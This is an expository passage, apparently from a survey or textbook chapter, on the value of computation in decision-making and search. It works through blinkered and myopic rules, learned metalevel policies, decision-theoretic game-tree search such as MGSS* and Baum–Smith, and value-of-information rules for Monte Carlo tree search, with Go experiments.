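*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (Tolpin, 2009) proposes "semi-myopic" methods that fall between valuing one measurement and valuing every possible sequence of measurements. One of them, the "blinkered" value, considers any number of measurements, but all of the same item. In tests on items with normally distributed values, it did much better than the myopic value, which considers only one measurement.

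Hay and colleagues turned this into a rule for sequential decisions. For each action, the blinkered planner finds the best plan that simulates only that action. The plan can react to results, for example by stopping after a failure, and this makes a difference in the example with A at 0.7. The planner then runs the first simulation of the most valuable plan and reconsiders all the actions before running another.

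| How the planner values a simulation of B | Highest price at which it starts |
|---|---|
| As the last simulation (myopic) | never starts |
| As part of a batch of fixed size | 0.0083 |
| As part of a plan that can stop early (blinkered) | 0.0136 |

B is the only uncertain action here, so the blinkered plan is also optimal. In general, the blinkered value is at least the myopic value, because blinkered plans include stopping after one simulation. It is at most the optimal value, because the optimal planner could follow any blinkered plan.

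The blinkered planner can fall short of the optimum when it needs to learn about two actions together. Suppose the motorway is worth 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability, the hill road is worth 0.5 or 0.7 with equal probability, and the planner can look up either value exactly, with a penalty of 0.01 per lookup. The motorway has the higher mean, 0.7 against 0.6. Looking up only one road cannot change the choice, because the hill road's best value only ties with the motorway's mean, and the motorway's worst value only ties with the hill road's mean. The blinkered planner therefore stops without looking up either. A better plan looks up the motorway and then, if its value is 0.6, the hill road. This plan gains 0.1 with probability 1/4 and has an average penalty of 0.015, for a net value of 0.01.

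The blinkered rule takes little compute when each computation informs the planner about only one action. When evaluating that action, the planner can treat all the others as a single fixed alternative, worth the highest of their posterior means. This splits the problem with $k$ actions into $k$ problems with one uncertain action each. For success-or-failure simulations, each is a version of the A and B problem, which the planner can solve exactly. Hay and colleagues solved it for 129 values of the alternative between 0 and 1 and interpolated between them. The work does not grow with the number of actions, and the planner can reuse the solutions for every decision with the same penalty per simulation.

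They tested the rule on problems with 25 actions and a wide range of penalties per simulation, running 1,000 trials. They scored each rule by the simple regret of its final choice plus the total penalty for its simulations. The blinkered rule did significantly better than all the others. The myopic rule stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because it soon reached a point where no single result could change its choice. A method that replaced the Beta distributions with normal approximations did quite well. UCB1 did not do well even with a good stopping rule, so its weakness was in choosing which actions to simulate.

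Adding measurements to a batch can bring increasing or diminishing returns. Shperberg and Shimony (2017), in *Some Properties of Batch Value of Information in the Selection Problem*, identified cases of each and used them to build approximately optimal batches, with choosing a wine as the example. The distinction matters because choosing measurements greedily has a performance guarantee when returns diminish.

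### Learning a mixture of values

The blinkered rule does not carry over directly to planning, because in a tree one result can affect the value of many paths. *Learning to select computations* takes a different approach, called Bayesian metalevel policy search. The benefit of computing optimally is at least the myopic value and at most the value of perfect information, so the method estimates it as a weighted mixture of quantities in that range:

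$$\widehat{\mathrm{VOC}} = w_1\,\mathrm{VOI}_1 + w_2\,\mathrm{VPI} + w_3\,\mathrm{VPI_{sub}} - w_4\,c$$

Here $\mathrm{VOI}_1$ is the myopic value before subtracting cost, and $\mathrm{VPI}$ is the value of perfect information about everything. $\mathrm{VPI_{sub}}$ is the value of perfect information about only the quantities relevant to the computation, such as the value of the one action it simulates. The first three weights add up to 1. The weight $w_4$ is at least 1, to account for the cost of possible later computations.

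The mixture avoids the myopic failure in the example where A is worth 0.7 and each simulation carries a penalty of 0.01. Suppose the myopic value and the value of perfect information each have weight 0.5, and $w_4 = 1.5$. The two perfect-information terms are equal because only one action is uncertain. Before any simulation, the estimate is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.045 − 0.015 = 0.0075, so the planner simulates B. If that simulation fails, the value of perfect information falls to 0.009, the estimate becomes negative, and the planner takes A.

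A program finds good weights by making many simulated decisions. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next weights to try. There are only three free weights, so this takes relatively few trials.

The first test was a prediction with two possible answers. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1. The program could gather up to 29 pieces of noisy evidence, with a penalty subtracted from its score for each. This problem is small enough to solve exactly, so the researchers could check how well the formula's terms account for the true value of a computation. The terms explained 91% of the variation in that value at the lowest penalty, 0.001, and all of it at 0.1. At 0.001 the best fit gave the larger weight to the value of perfect information, and at 0.1 it was the myopic value minus the penalty. The myopic rule is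 accurate when the penalty is high because an optimal planner would then rarely run a second computation. Wherever the optimal rule gathered more than one piece of evidence, the learned rule did between 7% and 36% better than the myopic rule, and it was never more than 5.2% below the optimum.

The next two tests were choosing among two to five actions using simulations that end in success or failure, and planning a path through a tree. Each state in the tree hides a reward of +1 or −1, and each computation reveals one state's reward. For the tree test, the researchers devised a recursive version of the blinkered rule, in which each computation after the first must be relevant to the one before it. The table gives the average reward minus a penalty for computation, measured per step for the trees.

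| Rule | Choosing among actions | Planning in trees |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mixture | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered (recursive in trees) | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | not reported |
| Computing as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The optimal rule scored 0.660 in the first column. The learned rule reached 98.4% of the optimum in the smallest trees, where the researchers could compute it.

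When choosing among independent actions, the blinkered rule does as well as the learned rule without training, and slightly better when the penalty per computation is very small. The learned rule's advantage appears in trees, and its lead over the myopic rule grew with their depth. The trees were much simpler than those in most planning problems. The largest had 127 states, and each computation revealed a reward exactly.

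The deep Q-network, a general-purpose learning program, had no formula to start from. It trained on more than 200,000 practice decisions, over five times as many as the learned mixture needed, but did worse than the myopic rule. The robot controllers in the previous section learned good computation budgets with a neural network, but they only had to choose how long to plan, not what to compute.

### A tornado and thirty cities

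The last test also counted the time spent choosing computations. In it, an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. A single supercomputer can simulate the damage to one city at a time, and each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that is badly hit.

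The manager should evacuate a city if the probability of severe damage is above 0.05. The probability starts at 0.1, so the manager evacuates by default. One reassuring simulation lowers it to exactly 0.05, where the two choices cost the same, so a first simulation of any city has a myopic value of zero. Two simulations are both reassuring with probability 0.855, which lowers the expected cost of not evacuating to 0.67. That is 0.33 less than the cost of evacuating, so running two simulations is worth 0.285.

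The researchers compared the learned rule with dividing the simulations equally among the cities. Choosing a simulation took about 1 millisecond with 10 cities and 3 milliseconds with 30. Even with an allowance of 3.6 seconds per choice, the learned rule ran at most one fewer simulation, and its better choices more than made up for that. The benefit was larger with 30 cities, and largest when simulations were of intermediate length. In further tests with much faster simulations, the learned rule often won even when the time it spent choosing halved the number of simulations it could run. It lost when a simulation took much less time than choosing one.

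The method was not compared with the myopic or blinkered rules here, so the result shows that selecting simulations is worth the overhead but not which way of selecting them is best. The method is also limited because computing the exact value of perfect information takes exponentially more work as the number of unknown quantities grows, and because the planner needs an exact model of what its own computations do.

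### From programs to people

Later work has applied learned rules for choosing computations to human decisions, where a computation can be looking up a fact or thinking through one step of a plan. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) uses the same weighted formula to find efficient strategies for problems that people can plan at more than one level. Such a strategy is hard to teach because it consists of numerical weights rather than instructions a person could follow.

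Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, developed a program that translates such rules into flowcharts. It records many examples of a learned rule choosing computations, groups similar examples, and looks for the largest set of groups that a short logical rule can describe accurately without losing much performance. It discards behaviour that no simple rule can capture. In three large experiments, each with a different kind of three-step decision problem, people who received the flowcharts planned better and made better decisions. In a fourth experiment, the flowcharts were more effective than training people with performance feedback that included what the right decision would have been.

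## Early use in game-tree search

In the late 1980s Russell and Wefald tested the myopic rule on Othello, a two-player board game. The basic computation in game programs of that time was expanding a leaf, a position at the edge of the search tree, rather than simulating a whole game. To expand a leaf, the program generated the positions one move ahead and scored each with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates a position's strength from the state of the board.

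### Minimax and alpha-beta

A minimax search looks ahead a fixed number of moves, scores the positions it reaches, and passes the scores back towards the root. A position takes the highest score among its successors if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's.

Alpha-beta search chooses the same move as full minimax search with less work. As soon as it finds a reply that makes a move no better than one it has already evaluated, it skips the other replies to that move.

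### The value of expanding a leaf

Russell and Wefald let the program choose each leaf separately. Let $\alpha$ be the score of the favourite, the move that is currently best, and let $p_{ij}$ be the probability density of the new score of move $i$ after the program expands leaf $j$ below it. If $i$ is not the favourite, the expansion is useful only if it lifts $i$ above $\alpha$, and its expected benefit is

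$$\int_\alpha^\infty (x-\alpha)\,p_{ij}(x)\,dx$$

If leaf $j$ lies below the favourite, the expansion is useful only if it drops the favourite below the runner-up. With $\beta$ as the runner-up's score, the benefit is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\beta} (\beta-x)\,p_{ij}(x)\,dx$$

In both cases, the program weights each possible improvement in its choice by its probability.

Besides the single-step assumption, these formulas rely on subtree independence, meaning that expanding a leaf below one move does not change the scores of the other moves. The program therefore needs the density of only one new score. Subtree independence fails when different orders of moves lead to the same position, because one expansion then affects several moves.

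Suppose a program has three moves, each with two possible replies, and expanding a reply raises or lowers that reply's score by 0.25 with equal probability.

| Move (minimax score) | Reply | Score of reply | Benefit of expanding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.60) | A1 | 0.60 | 0.075 |
| A | A2 | 0.65 | 0.050 |
| B (0.50) | B1 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| B | B2 | 0.70 | 0 |
| C (0.30) | C1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | C2 | 0.55 | 0 |

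A1 has the highest benefit. Half the time, its score falls to 0.35, and the program can then switch to B and gain 0.15. Raising B1 to 0.75 would lift B only to 0.70, because the opponent could then choose B2.

The program has to compare its new choice with the favourite's new score, not its old one, because minimax scores don't behave like posterior means, whose expected future value equals their present value. Expanding A1 moves A's minimax score from 0.60 to either 0.35 or 0.65, which average 0.50. The new maximum minus the old maximum would average −0.025, although the expansion can only help the program choose.

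### Leaves that cannot matter

Half the leaves in the table have no benefit, and a program can often determine this without calculating any integrals. The opponent will choose the lowest reply, so raising B2 cannot raise B, and lowering it only makes B worse. Raising C1 can raise C to at most 0.55, which is below A. Russell and Wefald call such a leaf irrelevant because no change in its score can change the favourite.

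Russell gives two bounds that generalise these cases to deeper trees, for leaves below any move except the favourite. The bound $\delta$ is the highest score that the root move could reach if the leaf's score rose without limit. For C1 it is 0.55. If $\delta$ is no higher than $\alpha$, the program can ignore the leaf. The bound $\gamma$ is the score that a position must exceed to affect the root move. Where the program has a choice lower in the tree, another option matters only if it can beat the program's current best option there. The program can drop a position and everything below it if one known reply already keeps the position's score below $\gamma$.

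Under minimax, the benefit of a relevant leaf below a rival move is then

$$\int_\alpha^\delta (x-\alpha)\,p_j(x)\,dx + (\delta-\alpha)\,P(x>\delta)$$

where $p_j$ is the density of the leaf's own new score $x$. For B1 the second term supplies the whole benefit, (0.70 − 0.60) × 0.5 = 0.05.

### MGSS*

Russell and Wefald's program, MGSS\*, uses these results as follows.

1. Expand the root and score the position after each move.
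2. Find the leaves that could change the choice of move, and calculate the expected benefit of expanding each one minus the cost of the time.
3. Expand the leaf with the highest net value, generating and scoring all its successors.
4. Pass the new scores up the tree by minimax and update the bounds.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no expansion has a positive net value, then play the move with the highest score.

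The densities come from recorded Othello statistics. Russell and Wefald report that MGSS\* soundly beat an alpha-beta program while expanding significantly fewer nodes. Both programs used the same evaluation function, so the advantage came from the choice of what to search.

They also concede that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general". In a game tree it fails for a reason unrelated to noise in the results. Suppose A is certain to be worth 0.6 and B has two replies that both score 0.5. Raising either reply alone leaves B at 0.5, since the opponent would choose the other, so MGSS\* gives each expansion a value of zero and plays A. If each reply can move by 0.25 as before, both rise with probability 1/4, and B is then worth 0.75. Expanding both is therefore worth 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375.

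David McAllester's "conspiracy numbers" count how many leaves would have to change to change a result. MGSS\* can search only while changing a single leaf is enough to change the result. In a survey of these methods in *Rational partial state-graph search*, Frank notes that MGSS\* reaches this limit very quickly in practice.

### One successor at a time

MGSS\* generates all the successors of a leaf at once, even if the first one shows that the position is worthless. Alpha-beta would stop there. Russell's 1990 program, MGSS2, avoids this problem by deciding after each successor whether to score another.

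It therefore needs a value for a position that it has only partly examined. Suppose that it is the opponent's turn, the lowest score so far is $m$, and $l$ replies remain unscored. If their scores are independent draws from a distribution with density $q$ and cumulative distribution $Q$, the lowest of the $l$ has density $p_l(x) = l\,q(x)(1-Q(x))^{l-1}$. The expected score of the position is then

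$$b_l(m) = m\,(1-Q(m))^l + \int_{-\infty}^{m} x\,p_l(x)\,dx$$

The first term covers the case where no remaining reply has a score lower than $m$. MGSS2 uses this function, and its mirror image for the program's own turns, in place of minimum and maximum when it passes scores up the tree.

For example, suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest so far is 0.3, and four replies remain. Alpha-beta gives only an upper bound of 0.3, whereas the formula gives an expected score of 0.166. If the favourite is worth 0.2, scoring one more reply has no value, since even a high score would raise the estimate only to 0.190. Scoring several replies can be worthwhile, because several high scores could raise the estimate above 0.2.

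| Further replies scored | Expected benefit | Benefit per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0098 | 0.0049 |
| 3 | 0.0222 | 0.0074 |
| 4 | 0.0319 | 0.0080 |

MGSS2 ranks a position by its highest benefit per reply, much as the KG(\*) procedure ranks batches of measurements. This relaxes the single-step assumption within one position, but the program still does not account for the value of expanding two different positions when neither expansion is useful alone.

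Russell tested MGSS2 against a standard alpha-beta search with the same evaluation function. The games began from random positions, and the two programs alternated as black. He set the cost of time separately for each match so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as its opponent.

| Alpha-beta depth | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Nodes, MGSS2 | Nodes, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
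| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

MGSS2 searched about a fifth as many nodes as alpha-beta at depth 2 and about a sixtieth as many at depth 6. The 6–2 score is weak evidence that it was the better player, because a player equal to its opponent would win at least six of eight games about 14% of the time. The node counts are more impressive, but the time spent on each node can differ between the two algorithms. At depth 6, MGSS2 is faster than alpha-beta only if it spends less than about sixty times as long on each node, including the time to choose it.

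Russell expected larger savings in Go, which has many more moves per position. He also noted that the program still generated successors in random order. A rule that generated promising moves first would make the estimates settle sooner.

### Baum and Smith's distributions

Frank (1994), in *Advances in Decision-Theoretic AI*, credits MGSS\* with the first principled rule for when to stop searching, but lists its faults. It assumed that errors in the leaf scores were normally distributed, and passing them up the tree required messy approximations. Its running time grew faster than the size of its tree. It also used a model of the errors to decide where to search, but then chose its final move by ordinary minimax, which treats the leaf scores as exact.

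Eric Baum and Warren Smith, at the NEC Research Institute, addressed all of these. Their evaluation function returns, for each leaf, a probability distribution over the scores the program might give the position after searching further. According to Frank, an early draft of the method obtained these distributions by sorting positions into classes and recording how much a deeper search changed the scores in each class.

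The program then passes whole distributions up the tree. If the successors are independent, the distribution at a position where the program moves is

$$P(V \le x) = \prod_i P(V_i \le x)$$

because the best successor is at most $x$ only if they all are. The opponent's positions use the same rule with the inequalities reversed. Take B again, with two replies that will each turn out to be worth 0.25 or 0.75. B is worth 0.75 only if both replies are, which has probability 1/4, so its mean is 0.375. Minimax gives 0.5, because it ignores the opponent's chance to choose after learning more.

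To decide what to expand, the program first calculates the value of perfect information about all its leaves, which is 0.0375 in the example. It then scores each leaf by its expected step size, the average absolute change in that quantity when the leaf's value becomes known. The value of perfect information doubles to 0.075 if one of B's replies turns out to be worth 0.75 and falls to zero if the reply is worth 0.25. The change is 0.0375 either way, so the expected step size is also 0.0375, and the program expands a leaf that MGSS\* would ignore.

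Taking the absolute value is essential because the rise and the fall cancel on average, which is why the expansion has no myopic value. According to Frank, both count because a rise stops the program from moving too early and a fall keeps it from wasting time on more search. The step size is still a heuristic, and Baum and Smith proved that no score for single leaves can always add up to the true value of expanding a set of them.

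The program expands a fixed fraction of its leaves, those with the largest step sizes, before it recalculates every distribution, because recalculating after each expansion would be slow. The total work then grows in proportion to the size of the final tree, but the program follows a single forced line of play less deeply than it ideally would, because it must expand many other leaves with each move along that line.

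The independence assumption is the most doubtful part. Frank tested it in noughts and crosses by measuring how much the uncertainty about a position's true result falls when one learns the result of a sibling position. It fell by about 12% when Frank weighted positions by how often they arise in random play. It fell by 7% in the same tree with random results at the end of each game, so much of the apparent dependence came from the method of measurement. But Frank tested only pairs of positions, and in early trials Baum and Smith's algorithm worked best with a high setting of a parameter that corrects for dependence.

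Baum and Smith (1997), in *A Bayesian-Approach to Relevance in Game Playing*, confirm that real games violate the assumption significantly. With their way of valuing a tree, a program nevertheless played significantly better than one using minimax when both searched the same tree. They tested the method in Othello, the sowing games Kalah and Warri, and other games. When their program also chose which nodes to expand, it beat a highly ranked, directly comparable alpha-beta program at Othello, even when its opponent had considerably more time. This is stronger evidence than Russell's node counts because it accounts for the time spent choosing what to expand. The program also performed well against the three best programs on the Internet Othello Server.

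### Why alpha-beta programs stayed ahead

These results did not displace alpha-beta, partly because the best alpha-beta programs were far more efficient than a plain fixed-depth search. Alpha-beta examines the fewest leaves, about $b^{D/2}$, when it always tries the best move first. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, describes strong programs that come within a small constant factor of this minimum by ordering moves well and storing the results for positions they might reach again. A sixtyfold saving over a standard search would probably have been much smaller against these programs.

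Alpha-beta also has little overhead. It can discard most of a line after searching it, whereas a program that picks the most valuable leaf from the whole tree has to keep that tree in memory and update it. Chess programmers could therefore build the search into special hardware, as in the Deep Thought machine, and search deeper through speed alone.

Alpha-beta programs became more selective without calculating the value of each computation. Deep Thought searched further wherever one move was clearly better than its alternatives. The Othello program Logistello used ProbCut, which uses a shallow search to predict the result of a deep one and skips the deep search if it is very unlikely to matter. Like MGSS\*, ProbCut relies on recorded statistics about how scores change with depth, but it needs only one quick test per position.

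The Bayesian programs also required a lot of preparation. Frank was surprised that Smith was building the classes of chess positions by hand, along with a very large set of features for the evaluation function. Competing chess teams could put the same effort into improving a single score per position.

According to Schaeffer, by 2001 the best Othello programs were stronger than any human, and chess programs played at about the world champion's level. In *Generalized model for rational game tree search*, Radovilsky and Shimony (2004) still regarded brute-force search as the best contender in games such as chess, and proposed combining it with decision-theoretic control.

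## Choosing simulations at the root in Monte Carlo tree search

Unlike the alpha-beta programs, Go programs came to use Monte Carlo tree search, which made them much stronger. Most of them chose their simulations by UCT. Tolpin and Shimony complained that many people used UCT mainly because it had worked before. In 2012 they published two papers that applied the value of computation to the first step of each simulation, and a third with Hay and Russell.

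### Picking at the root, estimating below it

UCT applies the same rule at every node a simulation passes through, but at the root the planner only has to pick the best action. At a deeper node, it does not have to act yet and needs an accurate value to pass up the tree.

Suppose the simulated driver reaches the first junction and the motorway is flowing. To choose between the motorway and the hill road, the planner needs to know that staying on is worth 0.9, not just that it is better than turning off. Feldman and Domshlak (2012) point out in *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes* that even if an oracle named the best action at every node except the root, the planner could not compare the values of the root actions. The planner therefore has to find the best action at each deeper node and also estimate that action's value, and these two aims compete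 for simulations.

UCB1 is a reasonable compromise for the deeper nodes. It sends most simulations down the branch that looks best, so the average each node passes to its parent is close to that branch's value. Exploring evenly would send half the simulated cars off the flowing motorway, giving an average of 0.75 instead of one close to 0.9.

Tolpin and Shimony therefore use a rule suited to simple regret to choose the first action of each simulation, and UCB1 to choose all the later ones. They expected this to make the planner less sensitive to UCT's exploration constant. A large constant is better for simple regret and a small one for cumulative regret, but plain UCT has to use the same value for both.

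Tuisov gives a more recent account of what UCT leaves out, deriving UCT from the value of a simulation at the root through two approximations. The first replaces the simulation's effect on the root decision with its effect on the choice at the current node. The second replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each action's value. The first approximation changes nothing when the current node is the root, so a new rule for choosing simulations there only has to correct the second.

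### The half-greedy and square-root rules

The half-greedy rule simulates the action with the highest average half the time. Otherwise it picks one of the other actions at random. The square-root rule keeps the form of UCB1 but replaces the logarithm with a faster-growing function, so the planner simulates the action with the highest

$$\bar{x}_a + \sqrt{\frac{c\sqrt{M}}{m_a}}$$

As before, $\bar{x}_a$ is the average return of action $a$, $m_a$ is the number of its simulations and $M$ is the total. Because its bonus is larger, the square-root rule simulates the action with the highest average so far less often than UCB1 does. Suppose two actions have averages that stay 0.1 apart for a million simulations. With $c = 2$, the worse action gets about 93,000 of them under the square-root rule and about 2,500 under UCB1.

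Tolpin and Shimony proved that the simple regret of the half-greedy rule falls exponentially, as it does for uniform sampling. With many actions their bound is considerably tighter for the half-greedy rule, but this advantage comes from the method of proof, which bounds the error in each action's average separately. The choice between two actions depends on the error in the difference between their averages. With 32 actions and $n$ simulations, uniform sampling gives each action $n/32$, so the variance of the difference is proportional to $32/n + 32/n = 64/n$. The half-greedy rule gives the favourite $n/2$ and each other action $n/62$, so the variance of the difference between the favourite and another action is proportional to $2/n + 62/n$, which is also $64/n$. In the long run the half-greedy rule measures the favourite better and the other actions worse, and the two effects cancel. Any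 advantage over uniform sampling has to come earlier in the search, when the favourite changes among several good actions and they share the extra simulations.

For the square-root rule, they proved that simple regret eventually falls at least as fast as $e^{-c\sqrt{n}/2}$, which is faster than any power of $n$ but slower than the exponential rate. One would expect this from the theorem of Bubeck and colleagues, since the rule's cumulative regret grows like $\sqrt{n}$. The bound applies only to very large budgets, because its proof assumes that a worse action gets $c\sqrt{n}/\Delta^2$ simulations, where $\Delta$ is its gap from the best. In the example above, that would be 200,000 simulations, more than twice the true number.

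These guarantees apply to a choice among independent actions with no tree below them. Feldman and Domshlak note that in a full tree, neither this split nor the value-based rule of Hay and colleagues improves on UCT's worst case, in which simple regret falls only polynomially. Below the root, every simulation still follows UCB1, so the returns that reach the root depend on that rule.

### Bandits, trees and sailing boats

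Tolpin and Shimony first tested the rules on 10,000 random problems, each with 32 actions whose simulations either succeed or fail. Both new rules had lower average simple regret than UCB1 at every plotted budget. The square-root rule did better than the half-greedy rule at larger budgets.

The second test used random trees with two choices in a row. Each root action led to a node with two branches whose values summed to one, such as 0.9 and 0.1. That node was worth 0.9, but a planner that sampled its branches evenly would value it, and every other such node, at 0.5. Planners that sample evenly below the root therefore do badly on these trees, which test whether a planner can explore more at the root without losing what UCT does well lower down.

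With 16 or 64 root actions, one of the two split planners always had the lowest regret. The square-root version beat plain UCT except at small budgets. Both planners' advantage grew with the number of root actions.

The third test was Kocsis and Szepesvári's sailing problem, in which a boat must cross a lake as quickly as possible. The boat cannot sail straight into the wind and moves fastest with the wind behind it. Tolpin and Shimony ran each planner on a 6 × 6 lake with a range of exploration constants.

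- With the best constant for each planner, UCT still did worse than both split planners.
- UCT's median result over all the constants was much worse than its best result. The difference was much smaller for the split planners.
- The square-root version beat UCT at every constant. The half-greedy version lost to it in a small range.
- The differences became larger on larger lakes.

The results support the claims about both tuning and regret, but they do not show that the form of the root rule matters much. Tolpin and Shimony expected that UCT with a larger exploration constant at the root than elsewhere would also beat plain UCT, and this would be the simplest way to explore more at the root.

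### Estimating the value of a simulation without a prior

Neither rule calculates the value of a simulation. The half-greedy rule does not depend on how far each other action is behind the current best, and the square-root rule does not depend on whether a simulation could change which action is chosen. Calculating the value directly is difficult because most planners have no prior and the myopic value of a single simulation is usually zero.

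Tolpin and Shimony replaced the exact value with a rough estimate that needs only averages and counts. Let $\alpha$ be the action with the highest average and $\beta$ the runner-up. The estimate combines three quantities.

1. The gain from a switch. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so a rival can be worth at most 1, and switching to it can gain at most $1-\bar{x}_\alpha$. If the planner simulates the favourite instead, the worst discovery is that $\alpha$ is worth 0, and switching to $\beta$ then gains $\bar{x}_\beta$.
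2. The chance of a switch. A rival that trails by $\Delta$ after $m$ simulations deserves to be chosen only if its average is at least $\Delta$ too low. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of such an error is at most $e^{-2\Delta^2 m}$.
3. The share of one simulation. The first two quantities describe what the planner could gain from learning the action's true value. One result moves an average over $m$ simulations by a fraction $1/(m+1)$ of the distance to that result, so the estimate divides by $m+1$.

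For the favourite, the product is

$$\mathrm{VOI}_\alpha \approx \frac{\bar{x}_\beta}{m_\alpha+1}\,e^{-2(\bar{x}_\alpha-\bar{x}_\beta)^2 m_\alpha}$$

and for any other action $i$ it is

$$\mathrm{VOI}_i \approx \frac{1-\bar{x}_\alpha}{m_i+1}\,e^{-2(\bar{x}_\alpha-\bar{x}_i)^2 m_i}$$

At the root, the planner simulates the action with the highest estimate.

The second step takes a shortcut. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the probability of the results so far if the rival were as good as the favourite. The planner needs the probability that the rival is that good given those results, which it cannot calculate without a prior. The estimate uses the bound on the first probability as if it were the second. Tolpin and Shimony thought it good enough for ranking simulations but too crude for deciding when to stop.

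The other two papers use slightly different constants. Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *VOI-aware MCTS*, and Hay and colleagues bound the value of spending all $N$ remaining simulations on one action. An earlier section gave their bound for a rival. For the favourite it is

$$\frac{2N\,\bar{x}_\beta}{m_\alpha}\,e^{-1.37(\bar{x}_\alpha-\bar{x}_\beta)^2 m_\alpha}$$

The factor $2N$ is the same for every action, so it does not affect the ranking. The exponent is weaker because the average after $N$ more simulations is itself uncertain. The exact factor in place of 1.37 is

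$$2\left(\frac{1+m/N}{1+\sqrt{m/N}}\right)^2$$

When $N$ is very large, the planner in effect learns the true value, and the factor is 2, as in the first pair of formulas. The factor is lowest, about 1.37, when $N$ is nearly six times $m$, so using 1.37 is safe for any budget.

Dividing by $m$ alone makes the bound very loose. With $m = 50$ simulations made and $N = 1{,}000$ left, $N/m$ is 20, but a switch cannot gain more than the distance between the favourite's average and 1. Tolpin and Shimony also give a tighter version that divides by $N+m$, which makes the fraction 0.95.

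### One state, worked through

Suppose a planner has three root actions with average returns of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30 after 100, 50 and 20 simulations. No single result can change its choice, because a return of 1 would raise the second action's average only to 0.559, and a return of 0 would lower the first action's only to 0.594. The third column below gives the number of extreme results in a row that would change the choice, all 0 for the first action and all 1 for the others.

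| Average | Simulations | Extreme results needed | Estimate, exponent 2 | Bound divided by $N$, exponent 1.37 | UCB1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 10 | 0.0033 | 0.0078 | 0.92 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 7 | 0.0061 | 0.0135 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 16 | 0.0005 | 0.0034 | 1.02 |

The UCB1 column uses a constant of 2 inside the square root, equivalent to $c = 1$ in the UCT formula given earlier. UCB1 simulates the third action because it has had few simulations. Both value estimates are highest for the second action, which is the easiest to turn into a new favourite. The square-root rule, also with a constant of 2, scores the actions 1.11, 1.27 and 1.44, so it simulates the third action too. The half-greedy rule simulates the first action with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4, although one of them trails the first by six times as much as the other does.

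UCB1 does not always explore more than the value rule. Suppose two actions have had 50 simulations each and average 0.40 and 0.35. Their UCB1 bonuses are equal, so UCB1 simulates the favourite. The value rule simulates the rival, because it estimates the value of a simulation at 0.0092 for the rival and 0.0053 for the favourite. With averages of 0.60 and 0.55, both rules would simulate the favourite. When two actions have had equally many simulations, the value rule picks the favourite only if the two averages add up to more than 1, because the favourite can then fall further than the rival can rise.

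The two rules differ more in the long run. If the averages in the table stayed the same for a million simulations, UCB1 would give about 9,000 of them to the second action, 300 to the third and the rest to the favourite. The value rule would give about 490,000 to each of the first two and 14,000 to the third. It balances the exponents, so the favourite and its closest rival get equal shares, and the other actions get shares inversely proportional to the square of their gaps from the favourite.

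### Tests with a fixed budget

Hay and colleagues compared the value rule with UCB1 on problems with 25 actions. Each action's success rate was a random number between 0 and 1, so the best two differed by about 0.04 on average. They tested fixed budgets that started at 200 simulations and doubled up to a limit of 2,000. Each planner used its whole budget, so the test measured only how well it chose simulations. They averaged the results over 10,000 trials.

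UCB1 did considerably worse than both versions of the value rule at every budget. One version used the bound with exponent 1.37. The other used a refinement that adds up the chances of overshoots of every size, instead of multiplying the largest possible gain by the chance of any switch. In the three-action example, the refinement gives the actions values of 0.0008, 0.0031 and 0.0011 per remaining simulation, in order. These are lower than before, and the third action now ranks above the favourite, but the rule still selects the second.

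Tolpin and Shimony found the same ordering with 32 actions and budgets from 32 to 1,024. The results in these problems are independent draws from fixed distributions, as the bounds assume. Both tests compared against only UCB1, which was already known to do poorly on simple regret.

Tolpin and Shimony also tested the value rule in trees against stronger alternatives, using it at the root, with UCT below, on the trees with mirrored branches and 32 root actions. It had lower regret than UCT, the half-greedy version and the square-root version. They report similar improvements in the sailing problem. The rule worked even though the bounds do not account for returns drifting as the tree grows.

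### Go against Pachi

Hay and colleagues then tested the value rule in Go on the small 9 × 9 board. They modified Pachi, a strong open-source program, so that one player used the rule to choose the first move of each simulation and the other used UCT throughout. They chose Pachi's plain UCT engine because the extra features of its stronger engines would have made the rule's effect hard to see.

In the first Go experiment in *VOI-aware MCTS*, both players had the same average number of simulations per move. The value rule won more games than UCT for most of the simulation budgets.

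Hay and colleagues added a stopping rule. The planner divides each bound by $N$ to get a value per simulation, and moves as soon as all these values fall below a threshold $c$, the value of a simulation at a later move. Hay and colleagues set $c$ by trying a range of thresholds. The planner saves unused simulations for its next move. The UCT player could also carry over unused simulations, but it kept Pachi's own rule of thumb for stopping early.

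The best threshold was about one millionth. If two moves average 0.60 and 0.50 and the planner uses the Hoeffding bound with exponent 1.37, it stops once each has had about 550 simulations. If they average 0.60 and 0.55, it needs about 1,900 each. If they average 0.60 and 0.59, the bound on the value of further simulation is still dozens of times the threshold after 7,500 simulations each, so the planner uses its whole budget. The planner can therefore use the simulations it saves on easy moves for hard ones.

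The comparison covered 1,000 games at each setting, with 5,000, 7,000, 10,000 or 15,000 simulations per move. With the threshold at one millionth, the value rule almost always beat UCT, and it won 64% of the games at 10,000 simulations. Luck alone would typically move the result of an even 1,000-game match by less than two percentage points, so this is a clear advantage. Stopping early and saving simulations for later moves helped most at intermediate budgets, because stopping early leads to bad moves when there are too few simulations, and a few more at a later move add little when there are already very many.

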